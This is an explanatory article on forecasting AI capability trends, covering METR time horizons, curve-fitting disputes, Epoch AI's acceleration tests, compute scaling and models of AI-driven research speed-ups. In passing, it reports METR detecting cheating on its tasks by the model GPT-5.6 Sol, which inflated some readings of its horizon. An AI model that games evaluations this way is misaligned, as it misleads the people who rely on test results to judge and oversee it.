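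METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date. The model's corrected horizon was 719 minutes, and the lower end of the interval was about 320. The enlarged task suite lengthened recent models' horizons by up to 55%. Raising the highest possible ceiling by 55% to allow for this gives about 400 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is still longer than that when METR's public tasks are excluded, at 431 minutes.

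Later models went further. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the likely ceiling of 200 minutes. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. But even the lowest estimate for that model, about 11 hours, is more than three times the likely ceiling.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal, who relies on a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new tasks make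 exact comparisons with the older suite unreliable, but a 40-hour week is 12 times the likely ceiling.

METR's original exponential was also far too low, though it came closer than the plateau forecast. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about 220 minutes for early February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached more than three times that.

These results are less direct evidence against the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Its forecast for February was too low for the same reason the exponential's was. The November figures are a better test of the model, and they show no plateau.

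Ge and colleagues later turned their argument into a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, with the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claims that the inflection point has already passed and that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but it does not mention Opus 4.6 or any other later model. The failure of the single logistic is consistent with the second claim, because it shows how quickly a close fit to past data can go wrong. A higher ceiling also remains possible, because a logistic curve that levels off at 10,000 hours would fit every horizon METR has published about as well as an exponential does.

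### Four trajectories that fit equally well

The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares several growth curves more fairly by fitting them all to the same data with the same method. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows that range as data come in.

The method comes from educational testing and resembles Nguyen and Fithian's model, which gave each task its own difficulty. Here, a task's difficulty is the sum of a term that rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it and a random amount. Each task also has its own slope, like α in the ECI's formula. The model estimates these quantities together with each AI system's ability and how ability changes over time.

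The author tried four shapes for that path. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic curve makes the horizon grow superexponentially, and a power law can make it grow faster or slower than an exponential. The fourth shape is an S-curve with a ceiling.

An S-curve in ability is roughly an S-curve in the logarithm of the horizon. The growth rate of the horizon then rises until the inflection point and falls afterwards, so a period of superexponential growth can come before a plateau. Ge and colleagues instead fitted an S-curve to the horizon in minutes, which means the growth rate falls from the start.

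All four shapes fitted METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, almost equally well. Each had a Brier score of 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A second measure, which estimates how well each model would predict results it has not seen, also failed to separate them. But their forecasts were very different:

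| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
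| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three shapes agree to within a year on when the horizon reaches one month of human work. Their dates for reaching 125 years of work, a threshold the author associates with AI able to take over coding, differ by two and a half years. The S-curve levels off before reaching either threshold. The author writes that forecasters choose among the four shapes based on their prior beliefs.

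The data gave some information about the shape of growth, since the power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth but the estimates pointed to faster-than-exponential growth. This does not rule out a ceiling, because the first half of an S-curve in ability also bends upward. In a separate model with a finite-time singularity, the data hardly changed the prior estimate of the singular date.

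A METR researcher objected in the comments that the data go back to 2019, and that shapes other than the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would probably not match the earlier trend. The author then repeated the analysis with all available models. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, though the trend had a visible kink that no single smooth curve captured. In a follow-up, Korenblit allowed the line to bend once, and the bend fitted best in early 2024. In the combination that predicts best, the bent line received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

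The author's other main claim, about levels, is that METR's horizon at 80% success is too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayesian model with a straight-line trend gives 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random. This 26-fold difference equals 4.7 doublings. At the Bayesian model's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, it delays a forecast by about 20 months, far less than the difference between a straight line and a plateau.

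The factor of ten is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not ten times shorter. The statistician suspects that the post's model treats errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, and recalled hearing that only about 60% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of three of measured times. The post's author agrees that all of its intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as known.

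### New S-curves in place of old ones

Even if every technique in AI has a ceiling, AI as a whole may keep improving as new techniques replace exhausted ones. The airspeed record rose this way. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, describes three or four generations of engines, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it.

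Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a series of this kind. Their simplified model multiplies k S-curves together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the standard logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Before the first inflection point, the product grows almost exactly as e^(kx). Between the first and the last, it keeps growing, but at a falling rate. After the last, it levels off and stays between ¼ and 1.

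A product's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Each factor here represents one technique and grows at a rate of 1 − σ(x − iα), where i is its place in the series. This rate is close to 1 well before the factor's inflection point and close to 0 well after it, so the total growth rate is roughly the number of techniques that have not yet reached their inflection points. With four techniques, it starts near 4 and drops to about 3, 2, 1 and finally 0.

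In this simplified model, growth is fastest at the beginning because every technique contributes from the start. METR's horizons, however, have grown at least as fast since 2024 as before. The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data is more realistic because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂ × reasoning, stays at 1 until reasoning arrives, then rises and levels off at 1 + γ₂. A new technique can therefore raise the growth rate for a while, and it adds a fixed number of doublings in total.

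A steady supply of such techniques can sustain exponential growth indefinitely, even though each technique has a ceiling. If each one eventually multiplies the horizon by eight and a new one arrives every year, the horizon grows eightfold a year on average. If one arrives every two years, it grows 2.8-fold a year. If they stop arriving, the horizon levels off once the last one is exhausted.

This result also requires the techniques to multiply one another's effects. If each one instead added eight hours to the horizon, a steady supply of new techniques would produce only linear growth. Ge and colleagues argue that the effects multiply because reasoning depends on a strong base model and substantially boosts what that model can do.

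There is no guarantee that another technique will follow. Ge and colleagues point out that breakthroughs have been common enough over the past decade to make extrapolation reasonable, but that they could stop. The airspeed record is also an example of how a series of S-curves can end for lack of money or interest, even where a faster technology is physically possible. According to Astral Codex Ten, it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since ramjets reached their limit, because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop something better.

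Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential must level off eventually, but objects to forecasters who assume that this is about to happen. Its examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates stabilising, and solar power forecasts that showed installations levelling off year after year while they kept growing. Its top example is Ge and colleagues' curve, because the next model after their analysis was far above it. These failures are hand-picked, so they show that people can predict a plateau much too early, but not how often they do.

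The essay recommends understanding the process behind the trend where possible. Epidemiologists can forecast the peak of an epidemic if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it, and an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. In both cases, knowledge of the ceiling comes from understanding the process rather than from the shape of the curve.

For poorly understood processes, the essay uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. It dates the start of the current era of AI to 2019, which gives another seven years, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%. The 22% comes from a formula in which a trend that has lasted a years has a probability of a/(a + t) of lasting another t years. With a = 7 and t = 2, the probability that the trend continues is 7/9, or 78%.

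Under the formula, the median remaining time is seven years and the average is infinite. The essay uses both "median" and "average." A distribution of the same family with an average of seven years gives a (7/9)², or 60%, chance that the trend lasts at least two more years, and so a 40% chance that it ends sooner.

The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster means. The essay's rule measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If growth sped up in early 2024, as Korenblit's bent line suggests, the faster trend was only about two and a half years old in mid-2026. For a trend of that age, the formula that gave 22% gives a 44% chance that the faster pace ends within two years, though growth could then return to its slower earlier rate rather than plateau.

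## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2024

Korenblit's bent line shows METR's trend changing in early 2024. Such a bend could appear if progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, if it moved to a faster pace and stayed there, or if its pace is still rising.

Suppose a capability index has been gaining seven points a year:

| Points gained in year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
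| One-off jump | 7 | 7 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| Steeper steady trend | 7 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Continuing acceleration | 7 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 20 |

By the end of the fourth year, the jump and the steeper trend have each added 42 points, and the accelerating path has added 38. In the fifth year, the jump adds 7 points, the steeper trend 14, and the accelerating path 20. An observer therefore needs data from well after the change to tell the three apart.

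The same patterns can appear in METR's time horizon, with gains counted in doublings. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart represents exponential growth, so growth is superexponential only if the line keeps curving upward.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared these possibilities on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks of widely differing difficulty, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and cannot use outside tools.

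Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Rate of change of the measure | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant | Exponential |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them | Exponential at two rates |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, but may change once | Exponential, with at most one change of rate |
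| Line with an added logarithmic term | Rises more and more slowly | Superexponential |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year | Superexponential |
| Power law with an exponent above 1 | Keeps rising | Superexponential |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage every year | Double exponential |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation to test how well each curve predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results, then added the next model to the fit and repeated the test. The first cutoffs for the other measures fell between January 2024 and January 2025, late enough to give each curve at least four or five points. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months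 after each cutoff, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

Epoch AI also varied the list of models, and its main conclusions held for all four versions: record-setting models only; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; and two daily series of the best score so far. One daily series rises gradually between records instead of in steps, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

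Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four measures that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line from 2023 onward. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

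The study's evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than its evidence for what shape the speed-up took. Epoch AI looked for close rivals to the best curve by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of a daily series, and checking whether another curve then did better. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate or rule out continuing acceleration.

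Fitting separate lines also relies on hindsight. By 2026 Epoch AI knew that reasoning models had marked a break, but nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first o1 models. Cross-validation keeps later scores out of each fit, but the choice of curves still depends on hindsight. The label "reasoning" also does not identify a single cause, because over the same few months developers gave models more computing power per answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning.

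### Doubling times and the choice of starting date

METR's time horizons have also grown faster in recent years, but the size of the speed-up depends on where the fit begins. METR published these doubling times in January 2026:

| Start of the fit | Older suite (170 tasks) | Enlarged suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

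On the enlarged suite, these doubling times correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. If growth sped up in 2024, a fit to data from 2019 onward averages the slower and faster periods and doesn't give the correct rate for either. A fit to data from 2024 onward leaves out the slower period but is based on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

Starting the measurement period later can also exaggerate the speed-up. On the enlarged suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. The average doubling time up to that point is 151 days from the March version but 116 days from the November version, because the later start leaves out eight months in which GPT-4's horizon hardly changed.

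*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave a more modest estimate in August 2025. It put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. METR's later fit to data from 2024 onward, using the older suite, gave 109 days. Faster progress in late 2025 can explain only part of this gap, so the two calculations must also use different models or starting points.

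The change of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those for newer models rose, Opus 4.5's by 11%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by 21%, which raised the growth rate by 26%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. For the years before 2023, it had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the long-term trend combines results from two suites.

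### One speed-up or several

If the pace rose once in 2024 and then held, slopes from later periods should roughly agree, and on the ECI they do. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

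These periods overlap, however, which can hide an acceleration. Suppose the two versions of the index are comparable and Epoch AI's figure covers the two years to autumn 2026. If the average was 14 points a year over those two years and 16.4 points a year over the last 14 months, it was only about 11 points a year over the first ten months. The pace would then have risen by about half. The gap between 14 and 16.4 could also come from differences between the two versions, in which case the pace may not have risen at all.

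Recent records leave the same question open. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the extrapolated trend for reasoning models before Astra. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 works out to about 19 points a year, but one record above the trend could be a jump, the start of a steeper trend or noise.

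Stronger evidence of a second speed-up comes from METR's finding that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR had access to the company's internal results from August to October 2026. Its broader estimate, for well-defined tasks, is a speed-up of about two times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes most of the increase to the use of AI in research.

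In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but this explanation no longer fits once the newer internal models are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded those models, was 1.7.

METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One company's progress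 can also speed up without any change at the frontier, for instance if it is catching up with a rival.

### A measurement explanation for the bend

The critic who questioned the vertical axes of the ECI and METR charts suggests that the tests may have changed in 2024, rather than the pace of AI progress. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critic estimates that the new benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones do.

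Steady improvement can look like a speed-up if researchers switch from short tests to long ones partway through. Suppose a system's success rate on single steps rises from 98% to 99% and then to 99.5%, halving its errors each time. Its score on a test of single steps rises by one percentage point and then by half a point, but its success rate on tasks that require 100 successful steps in a row rises from 13% to 37% and then to 61%.

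The ECI's formula should correct for such differences in sharpness, but only if all benchmarks share the same basic S-curve, which the critic doubts. The newer tests also focus on the kinds of problem reasoning models handle best, so the index may have shifted towards their strengths.

METR's suite also combines two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are very short, single actions, and most of the rest are longer and take many steps. The time-horizon trend steepens at about the point where models have mastered the short tasks. If the critic is right, the ECI and the time horizon are not independent evidence of the acceleration, because both came to depend on multi-step tests at around the same time.

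WeirdML V2, the measure that showed no speed-up, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, as the critic's explanation would predict. Epoch AI suggests instead that recent training has neglected the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The lack of a speed-up therefore fits either explanation.

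Researchers could get better evidence by recalculating the index using only benchmarks from before 2024, or using old and new benchmarks that are equally sharp at separating stronger models from weaker ones. The bend in the index should remain if AI progress really sped up, and shrink or disappear if the tests caused it. Many older benchmarks are now too easy to measure the best models, so a cleaner experiment would give old and new models the same new set of tasks, with similar sharpness from the easiest to the hardest.

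If a change in sharpness alone explained the apparent speed-up, the trend for newer non-reasoning models should steepen too. Epoch AI finds a slower trend for these models than for reasoning models, which is some evidence against the critic. It is not decisive, because tests that favour reasoning would also widen the gap between the two groups.

In a partial test of its own, METR found that dropping the very short tasks changed its time horizons by less than 10%, or about a seventh of a doubling. That is too little to explain the rapid growth since GPT-4. But the test does not make the comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-3 reliable, because their horizons depend heavily on those short tasks.

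### How far the latest horizons can be trusted

For most of its longest tasks, METR has only estimates of how long people take, and 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are especially likely to be overestimated, because some are in that group only due to an upward error. These errors inflate the time horizons of the strongest models but hardly affect those of models before Opus 4.5, so they can make progress appear to have sped up recently.

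METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no error. This correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well reduced it to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR considers these adjustments very uncertain, but they allow a rough check on the speed-up. The doubling times below are for the period from each GPT-4 version to Opus 4.6, using METR's January figures for GPT-4.

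| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | From GPT-4, March 2023 | From GPT-4, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 138 days | 108 days |
| 7 hours 38 minutes, adjusted for errors in task length | 151 days | 118 days |
| 5 hours 20 minutes, also without public tasks | 163 days | 127 days |

All six doubling times are shorter than the 196 days for the whole series since 2019, so the finding of faster growth does not depend on one favourable estimate. The size of the speed-up is much less certain. The shortest doubling time implies growth at 1.8 times the long-run average rate, and the longest only 1.2 times. The longest, 163 days, is also just inside METR's 95% interval for the long-run trend on its older suite, 162 to 223 days.

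METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent time horizons by up to a third of a doubling, which has little effect on the trend. The 89-day trend implies nearly eight doublings from the start of 2024 to Opus 4.5, so removing a third of a doubling lengthens the doubling time only to about 92 days.

The treatment of cheating affects GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon more than any of these adjustments, giving readings of about 11, 71 and more than 270 hours. METR's three doubling times on the enlarged suite, applied to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, predict a horizon of about 19 to 35 hours by late June. All three of Sol's readings are outside this range, so they don't indicate which trend is correct.

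METR's newer and longer tasks partly avoid the problem. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for November 2026. Although the tasks differ, this is close to the rate since 2024 on METR's older suite and does not suggest that growth has sped up further.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. This suits them to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have targeted both subjects. Progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

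METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that growth rates differed widely between fields. Time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions doubled every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It warned that researchers may choose benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid progress, which would leave slower fields out of the data.

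METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure the models' level of ability, but without earlier results on the same tasks, they cannot show whether progress on judgement has sped up.

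OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses records of real research work to estimate that, from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the tasks in these two groups as taking three and six hours, METR's success formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 21 minutes in October, a doubling time of about five months.

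The same calculation gives a much smaller rise at 80% success, from about 13 minutes to 17. This is consistent with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work has grown slowly, though both figures are far shorter than the tasks in the calculation. The calculation also compares only two dates, which give a single growth rate, so it cannot show whether that rate changed. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of task as the models improved.

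## Growing inputs and AI research: effects on the level and on the growth rate

AI developers have kept capability rising by putting far more computing power, or *compute*, into their systems every year. A trend that depends on growing inputs slows when those inputs grow more slowly, even if they never shrink. AI systems now also do part of the research, and this input grows as the systems improve. A forecaster needs to know whether more input raises capability once or makes it grow faster permanently.

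### A straight line from exponential compute

Suppose a capability index rises with the logarithm of compute:

index = a + b × ln(compute)

Every doubling of compute then adds the same number of points. Differentiating both sides shows that the index's rate of change is b times the growth rate of compute, so a company whose compute is enormous but constant makes no progress from it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates b at roughly 6.5 for the ECI, based on a regression across models. At that slope, each gain of 15 points takes a tenfold increase in compute.

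| Yearly growth in compute | Index points a year from compute |
|---|---|
| 5x | 10.5 |
| 3.3x | 7.8 |
| 2x | 4.5 |
| 1.4x | 2.2 |
| None | 0 |

If compute grows fivefold every year, the index rises in a straight line. If growth drops to 1.4x a year, the line becomes about a fifth as steep, because ln 1.4 is about a fifth of ln 5, but the index still has no ceiling. If the time horizon doubles with every five index points, its doubling time from compute alone would lengthen from just under six months to a little over two years, and the horizon would still grow exponentially.

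On this view, AI progress is linear and depends on exponentially growing resources. The returns to those resources diminish steeply, which can look like a plateau to anyone who expected capability to grow as fast as spending. Once spending can no longer outgrow the economy, compute will grow only about as fast as chips get cheaper. If that cut the pace of progress to a third, gains that used to take two and a half years would take seven and a half.

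Compute still appears to be growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although figures for models since 2024 are scarce. The world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever, so its growth will eventually have to slow unless chip production speeds up. Local opposition is another constraint, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures quoted in the paper.

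Better AI can also bring in more revenue, which buys chips to produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could speed up progress even without better software. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still finance much of their spending.

Capability also grows because developers learn to get more out of each chip. The paper uses an estimate that *software efficiency* triples every year, meaning that a given level of capability takes a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. If efficiency counts the same as extra compute, tripling it adds about 7 points a year. Adding the effect of four- to fivefold annual growth in compute brings the total to 16 to 18 points a year, somewhat more than Epoch AI's recent estimate of 14. One reason may be that newer models tend to have both more compute and better software,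 so the regression's estimate of the effect of compute can include gains that came from software.

If compute growth fell from 5x to 1.4x a year and software kept improving at the same pace, total progress would therefore fall by about half rather than four-fifths. But software progress may slow too, because some improvements may be useful only to developers with enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress in pretraining (a model's first and broadest stage of training) has been about 2.5x a year at the largest scales and only 1.5x at small ones.

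The paper's appendix gives an extreme example in which a halt in compute growth does create a ceiling on capability. In it, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is software quality. If T stays at 100, better software raises capability until A also reaches 100. After that, capability stays at 10,000 however good the software becomes.

### Jones's model of research

Software gets better because people work on it, and that work may become harder over time. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research that allows for this:

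dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = δ × L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays constant, A keeps rising, so the growth rate falls towards zero. Efficiency then follows a power law, which has no ceiling but eventually falls behind every exponential. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this means that λn = βg, and so

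g = (λ/β) × n

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and their number at any one time drops out of the equation.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and the number of researchers and efficiency both triple every year. One day a company doubles its research staff, and the larger staff continues to triple every year.

| Years later | Efficiency without the doubling | Efficiency with it | Ratio | Growth rate relative to normal |
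|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 9 | 17 | 1.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 27 | 53 | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| Limit | | | 2 | 1 |

The growth rate doubles at once, but most of the increase disappears within a year. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, so the company stays about seven and a half months ahead of its old path. Economists call this a *level effect*. A *growth effect* is a permanent increase in the growth rate, and in Jones's model it requires faster growth in the number of researchers. If the staff grew ninefold a year instead of threefold, efficiency would eventually grow ninefold a year too.

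If ideas did not get harder to find, β would be zero and a single doubling of the staff would raise the growth rate permanently. But the historical evidence indicates that ideas do get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. For AI, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find as well.

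### Adding AI researchers

Human researchers cannot triple in number every year for long, but AI researchers might. Ord derives the consequences for the case where AI does all the research. If a company devotes a fixed amount of compute C to running AI researchers, better software lets it run more of them on the same chips, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

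This is the growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p from earlier, with p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, p is above 1 and the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises. Progress then keeps speeding up even though the company adds no chips or people.

Other researchers state the same condition in terms of r = λ/β, the ratio of the growth rate of software efficiency to that of research effort in the steady state of Jones's model. It is also the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, doubling research effort leads to half a doubling of efficiency and hence half a doubling in the number of AI researchers. Those researchers add a quarter of a doubling, and the effect dies away. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

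Both p and r have their threshold at 1, since λ is larger than β in either case, but they are different quantities: p = 1 + β(r − 1). An r of 1.2 gives a p of 1.1 if β is 0.5, but only 1.02 if β is 0.1. From the same initial growth rate, the finite-time singularity is five times further away in the second case. Estimating r therefore shows whether growth accelerates, but says little about how sharply. (Ord's own text uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the two easy to confuse.)

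### Evidence on the returns to research

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains the best-known argument that r is above 1. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware if AI systems could do every task in AI research.

Eth and Davidson first estimate how fast software has improved. One analysis found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. It left out improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning. Another found that the cost of running a language model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed to that. They settle on a doubling time of about 6 months, or fourfold growth a year. They then compare this with growth in the number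 of human researchers, their measure of research effort, and conclude that software has probably grown faster.

Progress has been uneven across fields. Image-recognition software took 15 or 16 months to double in efficiency. Outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm families in one survey had hardly improved over several decades.

The answer depends heavily on which estimates a forecaster puts into the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues list figures for software progress of 3x, 3.5x and 10x a year. For research inputs, they cite growth of 2–3x a year in staff at leading AI companies and 3.3x in chips. Combining several of these figures with Eth and Davidson's 4x gives the following values of r:

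| Software efficiency grows by | Research effort grows 2x a year | 3x a year | 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4x a year | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10x a year | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Most of these values are above 1, but the estimates cover different periods and define software progress differently. The calculation also assumes a steady growth rate, which would no longer hold if AI had begun to speed up research.

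The main objection is that researchers need compute for experiments, and AI cannot supply more chips just by thinking faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Almost all the rest went into experiments.

The model can be changed slightly so that research effort is the product of labour and experiments, L^s × E^(1−s), where s is the share of labour. If the number of experiments E is fixed, the exponent p becomes 1 + sλ − β, and growth accelerates only if r is above 1/s. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If s is one-third, r would have to be above 3, and only one of the nine values in the table is.

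Eth and Davidson reply that better software also makes experiments cheaper. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, E grows along with L and the threshold returns to 1. This argument holds for experiments on small models. But if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, the number they can run depends on the hardware. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. An attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

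The formula also assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments must be used in nearly fixed proportions, adding AI researchers without more experiments soon stops helping.

The second obstacle Eth and Davidson discuss is that training a new model takes months. They think developers could shorten training runs as efficiency improves, but this would use up some of the gains that could otherwise make models more capable.

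### The research speed-up as a rate

Forecasters often summarise all this in one number, the *research speed-up*, which is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of AI research. A speed-up of 2x describes a rate, and the level it implies depends on how long it lasts and on the model of research.

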